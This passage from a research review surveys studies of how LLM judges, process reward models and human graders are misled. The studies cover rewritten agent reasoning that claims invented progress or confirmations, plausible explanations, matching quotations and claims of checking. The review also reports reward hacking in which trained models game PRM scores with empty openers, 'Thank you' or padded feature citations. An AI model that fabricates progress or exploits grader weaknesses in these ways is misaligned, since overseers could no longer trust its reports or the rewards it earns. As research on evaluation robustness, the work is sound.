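The effect of claiming "I have verified this" needs to be tested separately. Zhao and colleagues don't test phrases about self-verification at the end of a solution, which they leave to future work, and experiments that rewrite an agent's whole reasoning to sound more reflective change far more than one claim. A clean test would add the sentence to both right and wrong answers, and would include a version with a neutral sentence of the same length. The control matters because LLaMA3-70B accepted reasoning openers 78% of the time, which alone would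 suggest that reasoning language sways it, but it accepted responses with no words even more often.

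## How fabricated support moves LLM judges

On THEATER's chemistry questions, passages backing the wrong answer misled judges far more than phrases like "let me think", but those passages were outside the answers. Two studies from 2026 come closer to ordinary use by putting the support where a model would write it, in its own reasoning or explanation. They leave everything else the judge sees unchanged.

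### The wrong check-in date

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests judges of web agents, language models that carry out tasks on websites by clicking and typing. One agent had to look for a three-night stay at a hot spring resort in Beppu, Japan, starting on March 30, 2025. It wrote that it needed to select March 30, but then clicked on March 31. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the run as a failure because the date was wrong.

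The researchers then had another model rewrite the agent's reasoning and changed nothing else. In the new version, the agent says that it selected March 30 and that the system confirmed the date. At a later step, it says that both dates are set for a three-night stay, where it had originally written that it needed to correct the check-out date. The judge still had the same screenshots and the log showing the click on March 31, but this time it marked the run as a success. The claimed confirmation is an unverified check that cites an invented event, and a single line of the log contradicts it.

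The full experiment used 800 runs on 659 web tasks and nine judges that can read images. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's reasoning in five ways. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound confident or reflective ("let me think this through"). The other three misled the judge about what had happened by inventing progress, blaming the website for made-up problems, or redefining the task so that whatever the agent had done seemed to fulfil it.

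Invented progress did the most harm. The table gives its effect on three of the judges.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted, original reasoning | Failed runs accepted, invented progress | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 56% | 27 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 23% | 7.5 | 48% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 14% | 7.5 | 117% |

The published rates are consistent with a set of 360 failed runs and 440 successful ones. With those totals, the number of failed runs GPT-4o accepted rose from about 105 to about 203. GLM-4.1V, a much smaller open model, also had its acceptance rate for failed runs rise by 20 to 30 percentage points.

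According to the paper's abstract, manipulated reasoning can inflate false positive rates "by up to 90%". This is probably a relative increase, because GPT-4o started at 29% and a rise of 90 percentage points would take it past 100%. The figure is close to GPT-4o's relative increase of 94%, although o4-mini's was larger. Relative increases can also make the wrong judge look worst, since o4-mini accepted failed runs only a quarter as often as GPT-4o did after the rewrite.

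Style mattered less. Confident wording typically raised the false positive rate by 5 to 10 points, and reflective wording, the closest of the five to "let me double-check", had a smaller effect. Confident wording could still change the verdict in individual cases. One agent had to find the highest price paid in 2021 for a high-rise apartment in San Francisco's Mission Bay. It found a sale for $1.08 billion, recognised that the building was an office complex, and asked whether to keep looking. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this run once the reasoning sounded confident and systematic, although the agent never gave a price for an apartment.

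A smaller trial in the same paper probably overstates the effect of style. Two agents attempted 50 tasks, and one was told to sound confident and play down problems. They succeeded about equally often, but GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points, respectively. Part of that gap would exist without the confident style, because both judges accept about 30% of failed runs even when the reasoning is ordinary.

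To test whether the judges accepted the agent's claims because they couldn't read the screenshots well enough, the researchers gave GPT-4o written captions instead. Invented progress then raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points (a 76% relative increase), compared with 27.3 points with screenshots. Difficulty reading screenshots may therefore explain part of the effect, but invented progress still misled GPT-4o when it had a plain written description of the page.

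A judge's performance on honest reasoning was a poor guide to how easily invented progress would mislead it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.1V had almost the same F1 score, which combines the share of successes a judge recognises with the share of its acceptances that are right. Yet invented progress moved GLM-4.1V about three times as far. At least for these two judges, the false positive rate on honest reasoning would have been a better guide, at 31% for GLM-4.1V and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.

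Rewriting the agent's reasoning adds false claims, but it also removes honest admissions. In its original notes on a task about cruises through the Suez Canal, the agent admitted that page after page contained nothing relevant. The rewritten notes described the same clicks as a systematic review that had established that no such cruises existed, and the judge accepted this as a valid outcome. The judge may have changed its verdict because of the new claims, the missing admissions, or both. The 27 points for GPT-4o therefore measure the effect of replacing fairly candid reasoning with misleading reasoning. Adding one false sentence to an otherwise unchanged text might have a much smaller effect.

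The false positive rate also covers only failed runs, so it can't show whether the judges got worse at telling success from failure or just became more lenient.

### More lenient, or less able to tell?

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two possibilities. Suppose each answer makes an impression on the judge, on a single scale from bad to good. The impressions from right answers form a bell curve, and those from wrong answers form another of the same width, centred lower. The judge accepts every answer whose impression is above a cut-off.

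Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The decision criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. A criterion of zero favours neither verdict, and a negative one means that the judge leans toward acceptance. Both follow from two rejection rates:

$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})\right].$$

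Here *R*<sub>wrong</sub> is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, which is one minus the false positive rate, and *R*<sub>right</sub> is the share of right answers that it rejects. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, giving 0 for 50%, about −1 for 16% and about +1 for 84%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured both rates with a benchmark called JUPE. Its main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke invented details. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen judges then assessed these answers without a reference answer. They saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without an explanation of 80 to 100 words.

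For the plain explanations, GPT-5.4 mini had to justify each answer as if the answer were its own, without making up visual details. It had no instruction to deceive, but any explanation of a wrong answer must contain an error, so the explanation can act as fabricated support even when its writer is only mistaken.

| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
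| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| *z* of wrong answers rejected | −0.192 | −0.533 |
| *z* of right answers rejected | −0.729 | −1.146 |
| Decision criterion, *c* | −0.46 | −0.84 |
| Discriminability, *d′* | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Without an explanation, the criterion is (−0.192 − 0.729)/2, or −0.46. With one, it is (−0.533 − 1.146)/2, or −0.84. The change of −0.38 is a clear shift toward acceptance, while discriminability barely changes. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge before averaging and got nearly the same result, −0.39 for the criterion and +0.04 for discriminability. Their 95% interval for the change in discriminability runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so they can't rule out a modest gain or loss.

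The false positive rate rose from 57.6% to 70.3%. Judges accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation, once those answers came with a plausible one. But overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% depending on the kind of explanation.

Plausible explanations made the judges' acceptances slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right, and their rejections stronger evidence that it was wrong. Without explanations, the judges accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.33. With explanations, they accepted 87.4% of right answers and 70.3% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.24. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, an acceptance raises that chance to 57% without an explanation and 55% with one. A rejection raises the chance that the answer is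 wrong to 65% without an explanation and 70% with one.

Cai and colleagues describe the explanations as lowering the judge's bar for acceptance, but the rejection rates alone don't establish this. Both rates would fall in exactly the same way if the bar stayed where it was and an explanation made every answer look better by the same amount. A judge with a lowered bar should accept more answers whatever the explanation contains, but one that finds the explanation convincing should respond to its content.

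### An explanation has to fit the answer

Two control conditions suggest that content matters. In the first, the judges read generic text that claimed careful examination, systematic analysis and cross-referencing of labels, but mentioned nothing specific to the picture or question. This text, which was close to pure check-like wording, moved the average criterion by +0.08, slightly toward rejection. It drew its conclusion "with moderate confidence", so a bolder version might have been more persuasive.

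In the second control, the judges read reasoning about a different question from the same field. This irrelevant reasoning moved the criterion by +0.95, and the judges rejected 54% of the right answers even though it contained no argument against them.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found a similar reaction to irrelevant text. They inserted four true but unrelated statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of a model's reasoning about factual questions. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Since 44.8% of the answers were right, it must have rejected more than half of the right ones. When all four statements were false, GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers (23.4%), while the Qwen judges accepted fewer. Irrelevance seems to lower GPT-4o's acceptance rate more than falsehood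 does.

Persuasive language added nothing on average. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite the explanations with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, flattery and appeals to emotion. The rewritten explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 for plain ones. Three language models also rated how much rhetoric each technique produced, and the ratings did not correlate with the effect on the judges. Rejections fell by 15.2 points with threats, which scored highest for rhetoric, and by 14.4 with dense information, which scored lowest.

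Expert endorsement, one of the 41 techniques, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 13.9 points when the writer could see the image and by 11.6 when it could not. Its effect was larger than the plain explanation's in one case and smaller in the other. The expert's approval seems to add little when the text already gives specific reasons. In the study of mathematics solutions described earlier, the single sentence claiming expert verification may have had such erratic effects partly because it gave the judge no such reasons.

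The format mattered more than the rhetoric. In a variant with numerical ratings, the researchers merged the answer and its explanation into a single response, as models normally do. Ratings of wrong answers then rose by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 in the main format, and ratings of right answers also rose more.

### Which judges resist

Judges varied widely around these averages. When the eight open models saw explanations, their rejection rates for wrong answers fell by about 20 points. The rates fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models and rose for the other two.

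Those two were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Adding plain explanations raised the share of wrong answers rejected from 61.5% to 67.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28.1% to 38.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. They seem to be exceptions for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the added text was a plain explanation, step-by-step reasoning, persuasive text or the generic text. It became slightly stricter when given extra text, regardless of what that text said in support of the answer.

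Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its discriminability started at 0.17, close to guessing, and rose by 0.50 with plain explanations, but it also rose by 0.29 with the generic text, which contained nothing to learn from. Its improvement on wrong answers amounts to only 10 of 96. Luna did shift toward acceptance on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, so it would be unwise to treat it as immune.

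The commercial judges ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may understate how well they can resist fabricated support at higher settings. Both this study and *Gaming the Judge* also tested warnings and other remedies, which gave only partial protection.

Being able to answer a question helps a judge resist a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, but not completely. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easier questions. The judges could answer 93.2% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given and 77% when a persuasive one was. GPT-5.4 mini could answer 98.5% of the questions, but its rejection rate still fell by 7.2 points when the explanations were added.

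GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and explanations in the main set and also judged them. It rejected only 17.7% of the wrong answers even when they were shown without explanations, the lowest rate among the 14 judges. This fits the earlier finding on medical images that models are especially lenient toward their own mistakes.

### Genuine text that matches a wrong value

Accurate support can also mislead. On the photograph questions, plain explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%. Adding a red box around the object that the answer named lowered it further, to 50.3%. The box marked the object's location correctly but had no bearing on whether the object was the right answer.

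A genuine quotation can work in the same way. Ma, Wang and colleagues studied judges of tool calls, the requests a language model sends to other software, in *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026). To look up a rental car, for example, the model must supply the car's ID, and the judge estimates whether the ID is right. The judge usually sees a shortened record of what happened before the call.

The researchers took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the full record but not in the shortened version, and gave the judges authentic excerpts from around each place where the value occurred. They had chosen the excerpts because they contained the value, so any value in the record, right or wrong, would have had a match. The match was therefore no evidence that the value was correct.

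Even so, all four judges gave the wrong values higher scores, by between 14 and 39 points out of 100 on average. Three of them then accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59. The fourth judge, Qwen3.8-27B, which was the largest open model, accepted only two, although its scores also rose. With 59 cases the exact counts are rough, but the difference between two and 28 is too large to be due to chance.

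A related test shows that these judges strongly favor a value that appears in their input. The researchers placed the source of the right value past the end of the judge's input and left a wrong value in view. The judges scored the right value higher in only 27% to 40% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

A reference answer protects a judge only if it is correct. Ma and colleagues had a separate model read the full record and write a reference stating what each value should be and why. They selected references that named the right value, then replaced that value with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two benchmarks where the wrong values came from real models, the judges' acceptance of right values fell by 15 to 57 points and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points.

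References are normally trustworthy, so a judge that follows a wrong one isn't necessarily reasoning badly. This becomes dangerous when the model being assessed can influence the text that the judge treats as a reference. The judge may then trust a quoted source or a value "confirmed by the system" as if it were an independent answer key. Ma and colleagues tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters and specialised scoring models, so it remains unclear how far their findings apply to the strongest commercial judges.

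### The objection that explanations also help

Explanations also help judges recognise good work. In JUPE, they raised the acceptance of right answers from 76.7% to 87.4%. *Gaming the Judge* removed the agents' original, honest reasoning, and most of the judges it compared then recognised fewer of the successful runs, with a drop of up to 13 points for o4-mini. The share of their acceptances that were correct hardly improved. A list of clicks can be hard to interpret without reasoning that shows what the agent was trying to do.

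The strongest evidence that explanations help judges comes from school arithmetic. Tu and colleagues gave ten judges Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with the full reasoning behind them. Of the 500 answers, 470 were right. Qwen3-8B, judging its own answers without the reasoning, accepted 358 of the right ones and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. With the reasoning, it accepted 469 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones, which is 111 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones. Its discriminability rose from 0.97 to 1.75, though this rests on only 30 wrong answers. A judge can follow each step in arithmetic, so the reasoning may well have provided real evidence.

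Factual questions gave a very different result. A model can write a long, coherent argument from a false memory, and the judge often has no way to test it. Asked about the woman in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B named Amanda Kessel instead of Lisa Stelly. In its reasoning, it wrote "let me make sure" and then repeated the claim that Kessel had appeared in the video. Tu and colleagues use this case to show how reasoning misleads weaker judges.

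The next table covers 500 such questions, of which Qwen3-8B had answered 116 correctly. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts them into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only → with reasoning | Discriminability: answer only → with reasoning |
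|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning to detect errors, but their data give no sign that reading it helped the four judges tell right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 75.8% to 84.0%. More than three quarters of the answers were wrong, though, so any judge that became stricter would gain accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected far more wrong answers after reading the reasoning, but also 44% of the right ones. None of the judges shows a gain in discriminability, and the declines could be due to chance because only 116 answers were right.

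Even a strong judge that isn't persuaded by a small model's reasoning may be persuaded by a better writer's. Tu and colleagues found that every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger writer than Qwen3-8B.

Whether explanations do more good than harm therefore depends partly on how many of the answers are right. In JUPE, when judges saw a plain explanation, they lost 12.7 correct verdicts for every 100 wrong answers and gained 10.7 for every 100 right ones. At those rates, explanations raise accuracy when more than about 54% of the answers are right and lower it otherwise. If only 20% are right, accuracy falls by about eight points. Explanations therefore lower the judge's accuracy when developers train a model on problems it mostly gets wrong, and in training the judge's mistakes also become rewards.

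## How process reward models score steps, and what they miss

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, so a false step should get a low score however well the rest reads. A PRM should therefore be less likely to overlook a false step than a grader that gives one verdict on the whole text. PRMs do catch many false steps, but they also give high scores to steps that contain nothing that could be wrong, and models trained on PRM scores learn to write such steps.

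There seems to be no published test of whether adding a claim of checking to a solution raises its PRM score. In the available experiments, researchers reworded steps, inserted false assumptions or trained models on PRM scores, so the results are only indirect evidence about claimed checks.

### Where the step scores come from

Developers train a PRM on solutions whose steps are already labelled. For PRM800K, a set of 800,000 labels for steps in mathematics solutions, human annotators marked a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the solution, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it was wrong (Mittal and Arike, *C2-Faith*, 2026). In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) estimate that about 20% of these labels are wrong.

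A cheaper method uses rollouts, in which a language model completes the solution many times from a given step. The step's label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer, so a step gets 0.75 if six of eight attempts succeed. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines this label as an estimate of the probability of reaching the correct answer.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Qwen's PRM, reports that rollout labels worked less well than labels from people or an LLM judge. The model's developers therefore used both rollouts and an LLM judge, and kept only the labels on which the two agreed. The PRM could still learn from labels where persuasive text misled the judge, though the filter should remove those that the rollouts contradict.

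Human labels and rollout-based labels probably differ for a step like "let me double-check that". A human annotator would presumably label it neutral. Its rollout-based score should be higher if writing the phrase makes the model more likely to go back and find a mistake. A PRM trained on rollouts could therefore reasonably learn to score the phrase highly in the middle of a solution, but it would be wrong to do so at the end, where no further work follows.

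During training, the developers adjust the PRM to reduce a penalty. For a step with score *r* and a label *y* of 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong), the usual penalty, as Zheng and colleagues give it, is

$$-\,y\log r-(1-y)\log(1-r).$$

The training loss for a correct step is 0.11 if the PRM scores it 0.9 and 2.30 if the PRM scores it 0.1. This loss depends only on how closely the score matches the label. If correct steps in the training data share a writing style, the PRM can reduce its loss by giving higher scores to steps written in that style.

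Some newer PRMs write out an assessment before scoring. One version in *ScalePRM* (2025) returns only a verdict on each step, while another gives a reason before each verdict. Prompting an ordinary reasoning model to check steps is less dependable. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that changing a few words of the instructions could move the F1 score by three to four points, and that the model sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution it was given.

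### From step scores to one score

To choose between solutions or reward a model, developers have to turn the step scores into a single number. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used a different rule for each of two families of open PRMs. Skywork's PRM estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so they took the score of the last step. Qwen's PRM looks for the first error, so they took the lowest score:

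$$R_{\text{Skywork}} = r_n, \qquad R_{\text{Qwen}} = \min(r_1,\dots,r_n).$$

The wrong sum from earlier, 47 + 38 + 26 = 101, shows what each rule does with an empty step. The scores are invented.

| Step | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the units: 7 + 8 + 6 = 21. | 0.95 |
| 2 | Write down 1 and carry 1. | 0.15 |
| 3 | Add the tens: 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, so the total is 101. | 0.25 |
| 4 | Let me double-check that. | 0.90 |

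| Steps in the solution | Lowest score | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the minimum rule, step 4 doesn't change the total, because an added step could change it only by scoring below 0.15. Leaving out steps 2 and 3 would raise the total, even though the solution would then have no answer.

Under the last-step rule, the empty step raises the solution's score from 0.25 to 0.90. A good estimate of success would stay low, since the solution's total is wrong and no steps remain to correct it. But the rule uses only the last step's estimate, so if that estimate is wrong, the earlier steps' scores can't offset it.

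Under the minimum rule, even if step 4 finds the mistake and corrects the total to 111, the lowest score is still 0.15, because step 2 is still there. A real correction therefore scores no higher than the empty phrase, and a solution that never shows a mistake scores higher than both.

Real PRMs have trouble with corrections. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) compared their performance on solutions with no wrong steps and solutions that make a mistake and then correct it. Performance fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for Qwen's 7B PRM and from 0.93 to 0.59 for Skywork's, probably because earlier training methods treated every step after the first error as wrong, including the steps that repair it.

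### What rewording and false assumptions do to the scores

Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked where mathematics solutions go wrong, and compared the PRM scores before and after the edits. The summary statistics in the paper's appendix give these average changes for the 7B versions of both PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
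|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Of the edits, longer wording is the closest to check-like wording, and it lowered the scores very slightly, so padding a step doesn't seem to raise its score from these PRMs. In the printed example, though, the added words only spell out a division at greater length and don't suggest that anyone checked the result.

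A false assumption lowered Qwen's score far more than Skywork's, probably partly because of the scoring rules. If the score is the minimum across steps, one bad step is enough to lower it. With the last-step rule, an early false assumption matters only if it still affects the estimate at the end, and if the remaining steps are unchanged and correct, a high estimate may even be right. The −0.15 shows that Skywork's total is poor at detecting false statements, but it doesn't show how well the PRM predicts right answers.

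The changes in Qwen's scores also varied a good deal. The paper describes many scores falling by a full point and a sizeable group hardly moving. If every score had either fallen by a full point or stayed the same, an average change of −0.78 would mean that about 22% of the corrupted solutions kept their original score.

The paper's prose and captions partly conflict with these statistics. According to the prose, Skywork's PRM reliably penalises a swapped question, with a peak near −0.8, while Qwen's mostly misses it. In the table, Qwen's score falls further. One caption describes Qwen's PRM as missing false assumptions, which is hard to reconcile with −0.78. The paper consistently reports that rewording has a weak effect, but it is uncertain how the two PRMs compare on particular edits.

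### What models learn from step scores

Training a model on a PRM's scores is a harsher test, because the model can produce text that ordinary solutions rarely contain. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a PRM to train Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The PRM scored above the previous best on ProcessBench and ranked third among open PRMs on another benchmark of step errors.

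Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards that follow each step. Steps in which the model talked about its approach scored higher than steps in which it made wrong calculations, so it learned to write only about its approach and never solve the problem. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

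Cheng and colleagues then replaced the sum with the minimum, so only the lowest-scoring step set a solution's value. This worked much better. The best version of the model reached 49.3%, about the same as one they trained on known answers (48.3%), so training on a PRM's scores can improve a model.

But at about step 270, accuracy fell sharply while the PRM's scores rose, and similar failures appeared in every experiment that used only the PRM. The model had begun to return empty responses or phrases such as "Thank you." The PRM processes text in order, so it scored the phrase without any sign that the solution would stop there. Training stayed stable when known answers were available for a tenth of the problems, which suggests that it needed some outside evidence of correctness.

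Tiwari and colleagues saw an even quicker collapse. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. When they used Qwen's PRM to provide the reward, it reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The model answered every problem with the same single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

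The minimum rule, which scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, fails worst when the solution is only an opening sentence. The sentence contains no error, so its high score becomes the score of the whole solution. Many LLM judges also accept similar openers, even when they have a reference answer, but here the scoring rule explains the result without assuming that the grader tried to solve the problem.

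With Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. The solutions were long and elaborate.

Such a small model had little chance of solving AIME problems, so persuading the PRM was a much easier way to earn reward. The danger remains with easier problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 71% to 31% when it was trained on a PRM's scores.

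### Is 43% of the gain really style?

To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME and kept the mathematics the same. The average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 afterwards. Rewording reduced the 0.641 to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%.$$

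They attribute this 43% to style, although in their test on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02. The fall after training was about eight times as large.

Both results could be correct, because nearly all changes of wording may leave a PRM's scores unchanged while a few expressions still raise them too much. Those expressions would be rare in ordinary solutions, but a model rewarded for using them would write little else. The PRM could then pass a rewording test on ordinary text and still be easy to exploit in training.

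Model size may be a simpler explanation, though. The rewording test on ordinary solutions used Skywork's 7B PRM, while the training run used the 1.5B one. The smaller PRM may react more to any rewording, and it was much easier to exploit when the researchers optimised strings of tokens to raise its scores.

An obvious control is to reword the untrained model's solutions as well and score them with the same 1.5B PRM. If those scores also fell by 0.02, the style share would be (0.169 − 0.02)/0.395, or 38%. If they fell by 0.10, it would be 17%. Without the control, 43% is a reasonable first estimate with a wide margin of error.

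Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so the remaining 57% of the reward isn't evidence of better reasoning either. Much of it probably came from wrong mathematics that looked like progress. These wrong steps are fabricated support, and rewording would not remove them. For this model, false content may therefore have earned more reward than style did.

### When surplus reasons cost nothing

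A grader can also be lenient by failing to mark down useless material. This is hard to measure, because researchers rarely have a correct score for an explanation. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where the correct score is known. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A language model must explain each decision by naming the features responsible. Only 124,416 combinations of feature values exist, so a program can work out exactly which features matter.

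The true score combines the share of cited features that matter with the share of necessary features that the explanation cites. A lenient checker tests only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. If three features settle it, an explanation that cites just those three gets 1 on both measures. If the explanation also cites five irrelevant features, only 3/8 of its citations matter and the true score falls to about 0.55, but the lenient checker still gives it 1.

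Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each kind of score. When they trained it on the lenient checker's score, that score ended at 0.940 on new cases, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

The model had learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. In two runs with the lenient checker, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations also became shorter, from 65 to 57 words and from 68 to 58, so a developer would not have detected the padding by counting words.

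An imperfect grader doesn't always do this damage. The researchers also used an LLM judge to identify the cited features, and the true score reached 0.865, about as high as with exact scoring. The judge scored the worse of two explanations higher in only 9% of comparisons. It also tended to score explanations slightly too low, so the model had less to gain from padding.

In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the lenient checker always led to a lower true score than exact scoring did, and the difference was statistically clear in seven of them. The loss was smaller than in the original experiment, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with about 0.22.

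The lenient checkers here were fixed programs, so the numbers don't apply to PRMs. PRMs may well create the same incentive, though, because under the minimum rule a surplus step that scores well doesn't lower the solution's score either.

### LLM judges that score single steps

LLM judges can score steps too. Mittal and Arike took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which every step was right and had a language model replace one middle step with a plausible version that didn't follow from the steps before it. Three judges saw the solution up to that point and had to say whether the step followed. The researchers repeated the test with the original steps, so discriminability (*d′*) can be calculated.

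| Judge | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% | 2.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% | 2.15 |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted the fewest wrong steps, but only because it was stricter. It was no better than GPT-4.1 at telling right steps from wrong ones.

The wrong steps that o4-mini accepted contained more procedural language, such as "let", "substitute" and "just need", and fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. This is probably because the judge can compare a formula with the earlier steps, while a sentence about what to do next may only need to sound sensible to be accepted.

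This pattern is suggestive at best. It comes from one judge and about 36 accepted steps, and Mittal and Arike give no counts for the individual words. They also didn't add procedural language to otherwise identical steps, so the words may simply accompany errors that are harder to detect.

The judges were even worse at detecting missing steps. In another test, the researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4. Their average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of about 2.2 when it could also see the original solution and the deleted steps. Because this reference rating comes from a language model, the exact size of the overestimate is uncertain. Still, a judge that barely detects missing calculations would struggle to catch a model that has learned to leave them out.

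### Claimed checks and PRMs

Benchmarks for PRMs already contain some errors that resemble unverified checks. *PRMBench* (2025), with 6,216 samples, includes circular reasoning, in which a solution returns to an earlier step. A recheck that only restates its result would be an example. The benchmark also covers what *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes as over-confident errors. But detecting such errors is a different task from ignoring a claim of checking added to an otherwise unchanged solution.

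Training runs offer a little more evidence on whether PRMs overrate check-like wording. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) measured how often models wrote expressions such as "let's check" per 1,000 tokens as they trained on different rewards. With a standard PRM, these expressions hardly increased, and accuracy on mathematics problems collapsed early. If that PRM had strongly overrated such wording, the count should have risen, because models already use these phrases often and could easily add more. The early collapse weakens this argument, since the model may have found a quicker way to raise its score.

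Where the claim appears should also matter. Most PRMs score a step from the text up to that point, so "I have verified this" can't change the score of an earlier mistake. Under the minimum rule, a claim after the mistake can't raise the total above the mistake's score, but a promise at the start to verify every line might raise the score of a later error. Under the last-step rule, a claim at the very end could raise the total directly. If a PRM reads the whole solution before judging any step, a claim at the end could also affect how it judges a mistake near the beginning.

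## Human graders, and what RLHF teaches models about them

People usually read a whole answer before they approve it, so a claim at the end that the answer was checked can affect how they judge the rest of it. There seems to be no published experiment on how human graders respond when "I checked this" is added to an otherwise unchanged answer. Researchers have varied broader features, such as whether an answer comes with an explanation and how confident the explanation sounds. Wen and colleagues instead trained models to win approval and then measured how often people accepted the models' wrong answers.

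### Do explanations help people find wrong answers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not easily check the answers themselves. They gave high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. Each of five groups of 25 participants saw something different alongside the answers.

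The paper reports how many correct answers each group accepted and what share of the answers it accepted were correct. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discriminability (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| R1's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
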